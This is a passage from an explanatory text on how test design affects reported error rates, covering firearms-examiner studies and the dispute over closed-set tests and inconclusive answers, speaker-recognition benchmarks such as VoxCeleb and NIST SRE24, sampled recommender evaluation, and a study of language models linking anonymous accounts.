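PCAST objected to set-based tests mainly because the comparisons in them are not independent. Researchers like these tests because a few objects yield many comparisons. In one FBI study, examiners grouped the ten samples in each packet, which produced 45 pairs. But an examiner's answer on one pair limits the possible answers on others, so the 45 comparisons provide much less information than 45 separate trials. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center, a US military laboratory, compared these tests to a Sudoku puzzle, in which the first answers help to fill in the rest.

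The closed design makes this worse, in PCAST's view, because an examiner can get a perfect score by assigning each bullet to the most similar known. He can guess that every unknown has a match without being told. Fadul's team had not told its participants, but it admitted that they "could have assumed it was a closed set" from the answer sheet. An examiner becomes more certain of that guess as one unknown after another closely resembles a known.

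PCAST supported the argument by comparing the four closed studies with two others. In a later Miami-Dade study, two of the unknowns in each set came from a gun that was not among the knowns. Ames Laboratory, a national laboratory with no ties to law enforcement, ran the other study as a series of separate comparisons. For these two studies, the table counts only unknowns that did not come from the known gun or guns.

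| Design | Right answers | Undecided | False identifications | False identifications as a share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed sets (four studies) | 10,205 | 23 | 2 | 0.02% |
| Partly open sets (Miami-Dade) | 188 | 138 | 4 | 2.1% |
| Separate open trials (Ames) | 1,421 | 735 | 22 | 1.5% |

PCAST concluded that closed tests underestimate false identifications by a factor of roughly 100. The ratio is about 100 for Miami-Dade but nearer 80 for Ames. PCAST's table gives the Miami-Dade figure as 2.0%, but its text gives 2.1%, which is correct for 4 out of 192. In both open designs, examiners left over a third of the non-matching items undecided, compared with 0.2% of the unknowns in the closed designs.

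OSAC found several mistakes in PCAST's counts. PCAST counted 300 answers for Brundage instead of 450 and 6,600 for Hamby instead of 7,155, and it left out the second phase of Fadul's study. Correcting these mistakes only raises the closed-set error rate from 0.02% to 0.03%.

OSAC's more serious complaint is that the 0.02% is not a false-positive rate. A false-positive rate is the share of non-matching items that examiners wrongly match, but every unknown in the closed tests had a match. PCAST therefore divided the wrong assignments by all definite assignments and listed the result alongside rates for items with no match, so the three percentages in the last column do not measure the same thing.

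Counting wrong answers as a share of all the unknowns gives a fairer comparison. Fadul's team reported an overall error rate of 0.7% for the partly open study, about 35 times the closed-set figure. A later Department of Justice statement disputing PCAST's report lists 0.40% for the same study. But that rate is based on 2,745 answers, or 15 from each of 183 participants, and OSAC counts only ten unknowns in each set, so the 0.7% looks more reliable. PCAST was right that the partly open test had a higher error rate than the closed one, but its hundredfold gap exaggerates the difference.

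Format doesn't explain all of the rest of the gap either, because the studies used different guns and examiners. By a rough estimate from the earlier calculation, an examiner who picks the wrong one of ten candidates only twice in 10,000 tries has a d' of about 5.8. The same examiner, judging separate pairs with the threshold at the midpoint, would be wrong about 0.2% of the time. Format would then account for a tenfold difference, well short of the roughly 75-fold gap between 0.02% and 1.5%.

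This calculation ignores any help examiners got from the rest of the set, so it may overestimate their d'. It also treats them as equally skilled, although 5 of the 218 examiners in the Ames study made 20 of its 22 false identifications. Even so, a d' anywhere near 5.8 is far higher than the 1.35 of the observers who compared spectrograms with those of familiar speakers. The closed tests inflate firearms examiners' scores, but people who can't tell barrels apart could not have scored almost perfectly on them.

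### The examiners' case

OSAC and the Department of Justice both reply that the closed tests were hard in another way, because they used barrels made one after another. The tool can leave nearly the same marks on consecutive barrels, and an examiner might mistake these for the marks of a single gun. The researchers chose such barrels to provide the most similar wrong candidates they could find. Neither body expects them to appear often in real cases.

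This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that the tests were trivial. Hamby's participants could have confused neighbouring barrels and never did. But using similar barrels only makes it harder to choose the right one when it is present. It doesn't measure how often examiners name a barrel when the right one is absent, which is the error PCAST was worried about.

OSAC also rejects the Sudoku comparison because there were 15 unknowns and only ten barrels. An examiner who had assigned a bullet to barrel 4 could not rule out that barrel for the others, since another bullet might also have come from it. The tests therefore lacked the one-to-one structure that gave the lowest error rate in the calculation above. However, the examiner could still choose the closest barrel for each bullet, which requires no deduction.

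Both bodies add that examiners do not work on isolated pairs. A typical package of evidence may contain dozens of items, and the examiner has to work out which belong together. Closed-set tests reproduce this handling of items as a group, and the Department of Justice concludes that they simulate real casework. But investigators rarely know that every bullet came from one of the guns they have seized. Researchers can have examiners judge items as a group without guaranteeing that every bullet has a matching gun in the set, as Fadul's team did in its partly open study.

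Sometimes the guarantee is realistic. OSAC gives the example of a police shooting in which each officer admits firing. The examiner only has to work out which officer's gun fired which bullet, so an error rate from a closed-set test may suit the case better than one from separate pairs. This no longer holds if someone else might also have fired.

The Department of Justice argues more broadly that no single design is necessary to validate a method. PCAST had set six requirements for a proper study and wanted more than one study to meet them. It found that only the Ames study did, so it concluded that firearms analysis fell short of scientific validity. The Department replies that PCAST cited no authority for making the whole list compulsory. The US drug regulator's guidance, which PCAST had used as an analogy, is explicitly non-binding, and the international standard for testing laboratories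 lets laboratories choose their own designs. The Department would rather judge the research as a whole, because studies with different weaknesses can support one another.

It counts about twenty firearms studies with false-positive rates between zero and just over 1%, although its own list includes one at 1.7%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the list mixes percentages with different denominators and the closed-set studies all share the same weakness, which adding more of them can't correct. CSAFE's *Treatment of Inconclusives in the AFTE Range of Conclusions* (2020), a summary from a US research centre for forensic statistics, explains that researchers also can't calculate a proper error rate for an examiner's decisions to rule guns out when he has several known guns in front of him.

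The Department is right that laboratories can learn from more than one kind of study. The most useful study on its list for this dispute is a 2018 test with isolated pairs of cartridge cases. Its 126 participants made no false identifications, even though they had no other items in a set to help them rule out matches. A result like this answers PCAST's objection better than another round of the ten-barrel test would. By PCAST's account, when it asked for further well-designed studies after its report, the Department concluded that it had none to offer.

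### Setting up separate trials

The Ames study used separate problems instead. Each examiner received 15, each with one questioned cartridge case and three test fires from a single known gun. The three test fires helped the examiner see how much that gun's marks vary, without giving him another gun to compare it with. Five of the problems were matches and ten were not, but the examiners did not know this. PCAST's only reservation about this part of the design was that every examiner had the same proportion of matches, which it would have varied between examiners.

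A group-sorting test is still worth running if the real job is to sort items as a group. Its designer should include some unknowns with no match. Because the answers within a set depend on one another, the designer should also treat each set as one trial when calculating uncertainty.

To measure the error rate for a single comparison, a test needs independent trials with one unknown in each. The designer should use each item in only one trial and collect each answer before handing over the next problem. Otherwise, the examiner can go back and compare all the items. The instructions and answer sheet should not state or hint at how many trials are matches.

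## Choose the number and similarity of candidates

The designer of a test has to decide how many candidates to include and how closely they should resemble the person sought. Either choice can change the score as much as switching to a better system. Separate trials give the error rate for a single comparison, but a bank that checks a caller's voice against a list of known fraudsters makes one comparison for every person on the list, and each comparison could falsely flag the caller.

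### How false matches add up

Suppose a system wrongly declares a match in a share f of its comparisons between different speakers, and the caller is not on the list. The system rejects any one candidate with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, it rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − f)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

If f is 0.1%, or one false match per thousand comparisons, the risk of at least one false match is 0.4% with the four suspects from the first example, 1% with ten candidates, 9.5% with a hundred, and 63% with a thousand. With ten thousand, a false match is practically certain.

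A system can hold the risk steady by raising its threshold as the list grows, but it then misses more true matches. *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) gives miss rates at two thresholds for a ResNet-34, a common type of neural network, on a set of deliberately difficult voice comparisons. They supply the first two rows of this table:

| Candidates | False-match rate per comparison | Risk of at least one false match | True matches missed |
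|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 27.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% | about 50% |

The last row is an extrapolation. Under the bell-curve assumption, the first two rows give a sensitivity (d') of 4.2 and 4.3, and a system that sensitive would miss about half of true matches at the strictest threshold. A vendor who tested this network with ten candidates could truthfully claim that it finds 87% of the people it looks for at a 1% risk of a false match, but a customer with a thousand names on its list would have to accept a much higher risk or lose about half the matches.

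Closed-set tests also get harder as the number of candidates increases. The examiner in the previous section, who was wrong 10% of the time with ten candidates, would be wrong about 32% of the time with a hundred and 59% with a thousand. So 41% correct with a thousand candidates can reflect the same skill as 90% correct with ten. Errors can rise more slowly in practice. In the Michigan study, they rose only from about 7% with ten known speakers to 10% with forty.

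### When the comparisons are not independent

Some recordings of the unknown speaker produce more false matches than others. Suppose that one recording in ten is so noisy that it falsely matches 1% of all candidates, while the other nine never produce a false match. The average f is still 0.1%, but with a thousand candidates, the risk of at least one false match in a search is 10% instead of 63%. The average number of false matches per search is still one, because each noisy recording produces about ten.

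The risk of a false match can also depend on who the candidates are. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *ReDimNet2+*, describe "universal" voices, which a system ranks among the closest matches for many different speakers. In an extreme case, one person in a thousand would match everybody and nobody else would ever cause a false match. A random list of a thousand people would include at least one such voice 63% of the time, as the formula predicts. But any particular list would give a false match either for every outsider or for none, so a designer who tested only one list could report a false-match risk of 0% or 100%.

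Borodin and colleagues reduce the problem by lowering the scores of recordings that appear in too many other recordings' lists of nearest matches. They also favour pairs that appear in each other's lists or have neighbours in common. In one collection of YouTube speech, 76.9% of top-ranked recordings came from the right speaker after these adjustments, up from 74.1%. The method needs the whole collection at once, so it is a form of free comparison. An examiner with a single pair of recordings couldn't use it.

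The formula fails more seriously when candidates are chosen because they sound like the unknown speaker. If police arrest a suspect because he sounds like the caller, a false-match rate measured on random strangers understates the chance of falsely matching him, no matter how many strangers the test included.

### Equal error rate and the VoxCeleb lists

Researchers often test one automatic speaker recognition system on several sets of comparisons, and the results show how much the similarity of candidates matters. In most current systems, a neural network turns each recording into a long list of numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person and different lists for different people. The similarity score measures how closely two lists agree.

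Researchers usually summarise the results as an *equal error rate* (EER), the rate of false acceptances and false rejections at the threshold where the two are equal. In the first worked example, where d' was 2, the EER was 16%, at a threshold of 50. Under the bell-curve assumption, the EER is Φ(−d'/2), so an EER of 1% corresponds to a d' of about 4.65.

The EER doesn't depend on where the developer sets the threshold or on how many of the trials are matches, so it is convenient for comparing systems. But it describes performance at a threshold that may not suit any user. A system with an EER of 1%, searching a list of a thousand people at that threshold, would produce ten false matches per search on average.

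The most widely used recordings for this purpose come from VoxCeleb1, a collection of speech from online videos. It has three standard lists of trials, which are pairs of recordings to accept or reject as the same speaker. *Interpolating Speaker Identities in Embedding Space for Data Expansion* (2025) gives their sizes. The original list has 37,611 trials but only 40 speakers, while the extended list has 579,818 trials and all 1,251 speakers. The hard list has 550,894 trials, and both recordings in each trial come from people of the same sex and nationality. Engineers call the speaker in a non-matching trial an *impostor*, even if that person is not pretending to be anyone.

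Borodin and colleagues ran their own system and three others on all three lists, using four-second extracts throughout. The EERs were:

| System | Original | Extended | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDimNet2+ | 0.35% | 0.52% | 1.06% |
| CAM++ | 0.79% | 0.93% | 1.82% |
| ResNet34-LM | 0.81% | 0.93% | 1.68% |
| ECAPA512-LM | 0.88% | 1.07% | 1.97% |

Every system's error rate roughly doubles from the extended list to the hard one. Both lists draw on the same collection, so the most likely cause is that the hard list's impostors resemble the target speakers more closely. The original list gives the lowest error rates, but its 40 speakers form only 780 pairs, compared with more than 780,000 for the extended list. A few unusually similar or dissimilar voices could therefore shift the original list's results considerably.

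Recording length can matter even more than the list. An earlier version of ReDimNet2+ has a published EER of 0.99% on the hard list with whole recordings, but Borodin and colleagues measured 3.04% with four-second extracts. They caution that the shorter extracts may not explain the whole difference. Comparing systems across papers is therefore safe only if the papers used the same list and recording lengths.

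Easy impostors can lower the false-match rate even if the system has not improved. Suppose a system accepts 2% of impostors of the speaker's own sex and none of the opposite sex. If half the impostors in the test are of the opposite sex, the reported rate is 1%, and if 90% are, it is 0.2%. *Enhancing Dialogue Annotation with Speaker Characteristics Leveraging a Frozen LLM* (2025) describes a related effect, in which the EER fell after recordings of a third person were added to the test material. The paper attributes the drop to non-matching trials becoming easier to reject.

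### Picking a speaker and verifying one

Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman introduced VoxCeleb in 2017 for two tasks, closed-set identification among its 1,251 speakers and verification of one speaker at a time. Random guessing is right 0.08% of the time in identification and, if half the trials match, 50% of the time in verification. Verification was much less accurate then than it is now. *Enhancing Dialogue Annotation with Speaker Characteristics Leveraging a Frozen LLM* reports equal error rates (EERs) of 15.0% and 8.8% on the original list for two techniques that predate neural networks.

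A current system can appear to have almost solved the closed-set task while still making errors in verification. Before its last stage of training, ReDimNet2+ had an EER of 1.81% on the hard list. Borodin and colleagues also had the same network search the collection for the recording most similar to a given VoxCeleb1 recording. The recording it found was of the same speaker 99.96% of the time, so the error rate was 0.04%, about a fortieth of the EER.

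The search was easier because it always had a right answer, so the system needed no threshold. Each speaker also had many recordings in the collection, any of which would count as correct. A query could match another extract from the same video, which would share its microphone and background noise. The 99.96% is a fair measure of how well the network can find more speech by a person already in an archive, but not of how often it would accept the wrong caller at a bank.

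### How NIST chooses non-matching trials

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested speaker recognition systems since 1996. Its 2024 evaluation, the latest according to *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026), used phone calls and videos in Tunisian Arabic, French and English. The evaluation plan (NIST, 2024) excludes all trials between a man and a woman, so no system can raise its score by rejecting the easiest impostors. Both matching and non-matching trials include pairs in the same language and in different languages, and both include pairs of the same recording type (two phone calls or two videos) and pairs of a phone call and a video.

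NIST sorts the trials into eight groups, by the speaker's sex and by whether the language and the type of recording match. It calculates an error score for each group and averages the eight scores, so a large group of easy trials can't hide poor results in a small group of hard ones. Participants must also judge each trial without using information about the other speakers or recordings, which rules out free comparison.

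The cost reflects a search in which true matches are rare. NIST assumes that the speaker sought is present in 1 trial out of 100, or 1 out of 200, and that both kinds of error are equally harmful. In the first case the cost is

miss rate + 99 × false-match rate,

and in the second the multiplier is 199. The final figure averages the two. A system that rejects everybody scores 1, so a useful system has to score less. With these multipliers, a false-match rate of only 1% would already cost more than rejecting everybody.

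*The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven teams took part. One of them, from Johns Hopkins University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached an EER of 3.60% and a cost of 0.366 when it could train on any data. *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24* (Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues) reports an EER of 5.96% when the team used only the training data that NIST allowed for everyone. In a later version of the system, the EER was 2.98% for two recordings of the same type and 3.77% for a phone call against a video.

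Another team may have done better, since *STCON NIST SRE24 System* (Malykh, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) reports top places on the leaderboard. But outsiders can't easily establish the best error rate, because NIST leaves participants' names out of its published results and forbids teams to compare themselves publicly with named rivals without permission.

A system's rank can depend on which recordings the test uses. *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) compared a network trained on full-quality YouTube audio with one trained on a telephone-quality version. The first was far ahead on the hard VoxCeleb list, with an EER of 1.76% against 4.32%. After both networks were trained further on telephone calls, the second was slightly ahead on NIST's evaluation recordings, with 7.59% against 8.06%. The networks also differ in design,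 so the training audio may not be the only cause. Still, a buyer who relied on the VoxCeleb figures to choose a system for telephone calls would have picked the less accurate one.

A test with many trials may cover few people. NIST gave participants practice data with 1.17 million audio trials but only 20 speakers. If half were men and half women, as Villalba and colleagues' description implies, those speakers formed 90 same-sex pairs of different people. After Villalba and colleagues adapted their system to these speakers, its EER on them was 1.22%, about a third of its EER on the new speakers in the evaluation.

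### Scoring against a random sample

Designers of ranking systems have run into a similar problem. An online shop's recommendation system, for example, orders thousands of products by how much a customer is likely to want them. To test it, researchers hide a product that each customer chose and count how often the system ranks it in the top ten. Ranking every product takes a long time, so many researchers rank the hidden one against a small random sample of others, often 100.

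Suppose the shop has 10,000 products and the system ranks the hidden one 100th, which fails the top-ten standard. Of the 9,999 other products, 99 rank higher, so a random sample of 100 contains on average about one of them. The hidden product misses the top ten only if the sample contains at least ten of those 99, and the chance of that is less than one in ten million. Even a product ranked 1,000th would reach the top ten against such a sample about 45% of the time.

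Sampling raises some systems' scores more than others', so it can change which system looks best. Suppose system A ranks the hidden product first for half the customers and 5,000th for the rest, while system B always ranks it 100th. On the full list, A reaches the top ten half the time and B never does. With samples of 100, A still reaches the top ten half the time, but B almost always does. B then looks better, even though A is better by the shop's own standard.

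In 2020 Krichene and Rendle showed that this inconsistency affects all the usual measures of whether the right item is near the top. As *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) recounts, the exception is AUC, the probability that the right item ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. A random sample estimates that probability correctly. But system B also has the higher AUC on the full list, so AUC doesn't help a shop that can display only ten products.

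Krichene and Rendle advised researchers to avoid sampling where possible and proposed formulas for estimating the full result from a sampled one. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* warns that even the best of these estimates may be inaccurate. Other researchers have tried to improve the sample itself. In *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020), larger samples produced system rankings closer to those from the full list. A 2024 dissertation, *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System*, proposes an adaptive sampling method.

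The simplest remedy is to rank every candidate. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) used samples of 100 only to check an earlier paper's results, and ranked all the items in its other experiments. This seems the right default when the list is short enough. If the list is too long to rank in full, a designer should at least avoid measuring top-ten accuracy on a sample of about 100, where the top ten is a tenth of the list. Small random samples are also a problem in voice line-ups and in multiple-choice questions for AI models, because a few randomly chosen wrong candidates will seldom include the ones most easily mistaken for the right answer.

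### Identifying anonymous authors

Language models can now link an anonymous online account to its owner, but how alarming the result looks depends on the number of candidates. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 987 profiles from LinkedIn, a professional networking site, and tried to find the same people's accounts on the discussion site Hacker News. These people had linked the two accounts themselves, so the researchers knew the right answers. The researchers removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts before trying to match them.

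In their method, a language model first summarises what each person has revealed about themselves. A search program then finds the 100 accounts whose summaries are most similar to the LinkedIn profile. A second language model selects the likeliest one or none, and a third checks the selection and assigns it a confidence rating. The researchers set the minimum confidence for declaring a match so that 90% of declared matches were right, then measured the share of all 987 people the method identified. They did the same for the search program without the two later models.

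| Candidate accounts | Search alone | Search and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 74.0% | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |

The language models add only 10 percentage points to what the search achieves alone when there are ten candidates, but they double it when there are 89,000. A researcher who tested only the smallest set would have concluded that the models improve the search only slightly, and would have greatly overestimated how many people either method could identify on a real site.

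The full method loses about 9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in candidates. Extending that trend in a straight line, Lermen and colleagues estimate that the full method would identify 45% of people among a million candidates, and the search alone 12%. A straight line is a reasonable guess for one more tenfold increase, but it can't hold indefinitely. The line for the search alone reaches zero at about 7 million candidates, when some people would surely still be recognisable. The method also did well with small sets partly because the researchers drew them from the 89,000 accounts without looking for similar people. Ten software engineers from the same company would be harder to tell apart.

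The amount of evidence can matter more than the number of candidates. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched people's posts in one Reddit film forum with their posts in others, using a fixed set of 9,781 candidates. At the same 90% standard, the method identified 3.1% of people who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

Adding candidates doesn't necessarily reduce identifications if the system also gets better tools. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent summaries of 338 Hacker News users, without direct identifiers, and let it search the web. The candidates were in effect everyone with an online presence, yet the agent correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. The researchers note that these users were easier to identify than most anonymous users because they had publicly linked their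 accounts. The same caution applies to the figures in the table.

### Assembling the candidate set

The designer should start with the people or items that the system will be used on. For the threat on the answering machine, these might be men with the caller's accent, recorded over a telephone. A random sample from this group shows how often the system would wrongly identify a member of the group as the caller. The sample should include many people, because extra recordings of the same few add little information about how often strangers sound alike.

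Next, the designer can add the nearest impostors by searching a much larger collection for the voices most like each speaker's. A separate system or human listeners are better for this search, because if one of the systems being compared selects the voices, the test will be full of those that system is most likely to confuse, and its rivals will look better than they are.

Results for the nearest impostors should appear separately from those for the random sample, because a single average would depend on how many of each the designer included. Results for very similar candidates alone, such as the consecutively made gun barrels, also do not show the error rate with ordinary candidates.

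Finally, the designer should report the score at several list sizes, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, and at the size expected in use. The designer should test several lists of each size, because one list may contain an unusually confusable voice. The report should give the false-match and miss rates both at one fixed threshold and at thresholds adjusted to keep the false-match risk constant, because a user with a longer list will have to make that adjustment. If the real list is longer than any the designer can assemble, the designer can extrapolate from the measured sizes and should label the result as an extrapolation.

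## Include unknowns and count undecided answers

A test is closed if the person sought is always among the candidates, however carefully the designer chooses them. An open test needs trials in which that person is absent and a threshold for declaring a match. The designer then has two error rates to report, one for false identifications and one for missed ones.

Neither rate means much alone, because an examiner who never declares a match never makes a false identification. Cuellar (2025), in *The Neglected Error*, checked 28 studies of firearms examiners and found that fewer than half reported both rates. She points out that wrongly ruling out a match can also harm an innocent person. If investigators believe that one of four guns fired a bullet, an examiner who rules out three of them has in effect identified the fourth. If one of those three actually fired the bullet, the examiner has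 incriminated the owner of the wrong gun.

### Trials with no right candidate

The designer should fix the threshold before seeing the test scores. Suppose a voice test has 20 trials in which the caller is absent, and the designer sets the threshold just above the highest score from those trials. The test will then show no false identifications, however poor the system is. But a 21st trial of the same kind is as likely as any of the first 20 to produce the highest score, so it will exceed the threshold with probability 1/21, or about 4.8%. Developers can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one set of speakers and measuring both error rates on another. For human examiners, the designer can instead decide in advance what each permitted answer means and how to score it.

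Any figure that pools trials with the source present and trials with the source absent depends on the share of each. In the hardest open condition of the Michigan voiceprint study, for example, the error rate was 29.0% when the speaker was present and 7.5% when he was absent. There were equal numbers of each kind of trial, so the overall rate was 18%. If the examiners had behaved in the same way, the overall rate would have been 26.9% with the speaker absent from 10% of trials, and 9.7% with him absent from 90%.

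Examiners should not know what share of the problems are matches, because they can use it to adjust their answers. Someone who knows that five of 15 problems are matches, and has already found five clear ones, can safely reject the rest. The FBI and Ames Laboratory guarded against this in a study of 173 firearms examiners by varying the proportion of true matches from packet to packet. About a third of all the comparisons were true matches (Monson, Smith and Bajic, *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study*, 2022).

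A wrong belief about the share of non-matching items can also distort the results. In 2012 Knapp and Garvin presented a small firearms study in which some items had no match. Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis*, report that examiners gave 430 answers, of which 22, or 5.1%, were definite errors. But 21 of the 22 were false identifications, and examiners correctly ruled out a match only 32 times. Leaving out the 60 undecided answers, they were wrong on about 40% of the non-matching items. Even if all 60 concerned non-matching items and were included in the total, the error rate would be 19%.

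Ron Nichols, in a book on firearms identification, wrote that these errors occurred because many examiners had assumed that every item had a match, as in earlier tests. This is plausible, but the results can't separate the effect of this assumption from the difficulty of the items.

### How undecided answers lower the error rate

Most open-set tests let examiners decline to decide. Declining is often right in a real case, but it also lowers the reported error rate, so an examiner with very little skill can look nearly perfect by declining often enough.

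Suppose that similarity scores average 0 for different speakers and 1 for the same speaker, with a standard deviation of 1, so that sensitivity (d') is 1. An examiner who had to decide every pair, with a threshold halfway between the averages, would be wrong 31% of the time. If he declared a match only above 3 and a non-match only below −2, he would make an error in about 0.1% of all comparisons. But he would decide only 2.4% of them, and 5.6% of those decisions would be wrong.

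Chapnick and colleagues' study of 76 firearms examiners shows how much the counting method can change a real result. The examiners compared scans of fired cartridge cases on a computer and could declare an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result.

| Truth | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 453 | 38 | 0 | 491 |
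| Different guns | 3 | 254 | 436 | 693 |

The three false identifications are 0.4% of the 693 comparisons between different guns. Leaving out the inconclusive answers reduces the total to 439 and raises the rate to 0.7%. Counting the inconclusive answers as errors gives 257 errors, or 37%. This last figure shows how often the examination failed to establish that the guns were different. It is not a rate of false identification, because in 254 of the 257 cases the examiner made no identification. For cartridge cases from the same gun, the corresponding rates are zero, zero and 7.7%.

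Another problem with casework, as in the Michigan State Police's record, is that errors may never come to light. In 1986 Koenig published a survey of 2,000 voice comparisons by FBI examiners, who reached a decision in only a minority of them. The survey could record an error only when the outcome of the case exposed it. If examiners made 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and investigators discovered one mistake in ten, such a survey would report an error rate of 0.5% when the true rate was 5%.

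### The dispute over inconclusive answers

Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas set out four ways to treat inconclusive answers. An analyst can ignore them, count them as correct, count them as errors, or count them as eliminations. Dorfman and Valliant apply all four to the FBI and Ames study, with these error rates:

| Items compared | Ignored | Correct | Errors | Eliminations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
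| Bullets, different guns | 2.0% | 0.7% | 66.2% | 0.7% |
| Bullets, same gun | 3.7% | 2.9% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 1.9% | 0.9% | 51.5% | 0.9% |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 2.3% | 1.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |

Monson and colleagues, who designed that study, do not count inconclusive answers as errors. They think an examiner who gives one has rightly judged that the marks contain too little information, and should do so rather than risk a false identification, which courts regard as the worse mistake. They deliberately chose guns and ammunition that tend to leave few marks, so some comparisons may have been undecidable. But they also foresaw that examiners might answer "inconclusive" to avoid committing themselves.

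Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas want separate error rates for the examiner and for the whole process. A laboratory assessing an examiner should not count inconclusive answers as errors, because the profession's rules allow them. A court needs to know how often the process fails to establish the truth for any reason, including poor-quality marks, so it should count inconclusive answers as failures.

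Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas also doubt that poor marks explain most inconclusive answers. Poor marks should make examiners undecided about matching and non-matching items equally often. In the FBI and Ames study, however, examiners were undecided about 65% of the non-matching bullets and only 20% of the matching ones. Because other American studies show the same pattern, the three propose counting inconclusive answers as eliminations when calculating error rates.

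Dror and Scurich would instead divide inconclusive answers into right and wrong ones. They would count an inconclusive answer as an error if the marks were clear enough for a decision, and any definite answer as an error if they were not. They suggest that a panel of experts, or the majority of the examiners in the study, could judge which items were clear enough. Critics object that this can count a true answer as an error. An examiner who correctly says that two bullets came from different guns would be scored as wrong if the panel had found the marks too poor to tell.

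Dorfman and Valliant accept that most inconclusive answers in casework are not errors, but they call those in studies "potential errors". Examiners in a study know that researchers will check their answers and that their profession's reputation is at stake. They may therefore answer "inconclusive" for an item they would have identified in a real case. On this view, the FBI and Ames study shows only that the rate of false identifications of bullets lies between 0.7% and 66%.

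Some evidence suggests that the examiners' decisions were unstable. When examiners in the FBI and Ames study unknowingly received the same items again, they changed their answer for about 35% of non-matching bullets and 38% of non-matching cartridge cases. But these figures include changes between inconclusive and elimination, neither of which would incriminate anyone, so they don't show how many undecided answers could have become false identifications.

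Dorfman and Valliant also cite a study by Mattijssen and colleagues, in which an algorithm decided every comparison and was wrong 1.25% of the time. Examiners who saw some of the same comparisons were undecided about 28% of them. This suggests that some of the marks they left undecided contained enough information for a decision. But the study covered only one kind of mark from one model of pistol, and Dorfman and Valliant hesitate to generalise from it.

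Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, reject all 28 studies they found. They recommend calculating error rates twice, as the US drug regulator suggests for medical tests, first counting every inconclusive answer as an identification and then counting every one as an elimination. For cartridge cases in the FBI and Ames study, the first calculation gives about 51% false identifications and 1.8% false eliminations. The second gives 0.9% and 25.6%.

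This procedure shows why it is wrong to count inconclusive answers as correct. An analyst who does so takes the lower figure from each calculation, reporting 0.9% false identifications and 1.8% false eliminations. An inconclusive answer then counts as an elimination when the guns were different and as an identification when they were the same. No examiner could do that in a real case without already knowing whether the guns were the same.

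Cuellar and colleagues also raise objections that don't depend on how answers are counted. The examiners were volunteers, many did not finish, and no study used a representative sample of guns. The studies' margins of error also don't account for differences between individual guns. In the FBI and Ames study, the published range for the rate of false identifications of cartridge cases is about 0.5% to 1.6%. Cuellar and colleagues calculate that a range accounting for the small number of guns would include rates of 18% or more. The data can't rule out rates that high, but 18% is not an estimate of the true rate.

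The right way to count undecided answers depends on the decision the test supports. A suspect's lawyer who wants to know how often examiners falsely link a gun to a crime should divide false identifications by all non-matching comparisons, including the undecided ones. This gives 0.7% for the bullets and 0.9% for the cartridge cases. But those rates apply to casework only if examiners are as willing to remain undecided there as in the study, and Dorfman and Valliant give good reason to doubt that they are. To find out, laboratories would have to put test items into ordinary casework without telling the examiners, as Dorfman and Valliant recommend.

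### What an undecided answer can reveal

A later open-set study shows that an inconclusive answer can itself be evidence. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, tested 228 examiners with cartridge cases from pistols that had been in ordinary use. Each examiner received eight problems, each with three cartridge cases from one gun and a fourth that might have come from another. Between three and five of the eight were matches, and the researchers chose the number at random for each examiner. These are the 1,811 answers:

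| Truth | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 851 | 59 | 1 | 911 |
| Different guns | 5 | 323 | 572 | 900 |

When examiners gave a definite answer, they were right more than 99% of the time for both matches and non-matches. Over all comparisons, including those left undecided, they identified 93% of the matches but eliminated only 64% of the non-matches. The five false identifications are 0.6% of all non-matching comparisons, or 0.9% of those with a definite answer.

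Leaving out the inconclusive answers would also have hidden a difference between the two pistol models used, a Beretta and a HiPoint. The researchers expected the Beretta's marks to be harder to compare. Examiners recognised nearly 100% of the matches for both models when only definite answers are counted, but 87% for the Beretta and 99% for the HiPoint when all answers are counted.

Examiners were undecided about 36% of the non-matches, compared with 6.5% of the matches. One reason is that some laboratories forbid examiners to eliminate a gun based on microscopic marks alone. In the study, 18% of examiners never eliminated a gun. They identified every match and gave an inconclusive answer to every non-match. These examiners distinguished matches from non-matches perfectly, yet counting inconclusive answers as errors would give them a 100% error rate on the non-matches.

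Overall, an inconclusive answer was about 5.5 times as likely when the guns were different as when they were the same. If both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, an inconclusive answer should raise the probability of different guns from 50% to about 85%. The result favours the suspect, but a jury may take "inconclusive" to mean that the examination revealed nothing. For this reason, Guyll and colleagues want prosecutors to disclose such results to the defence.

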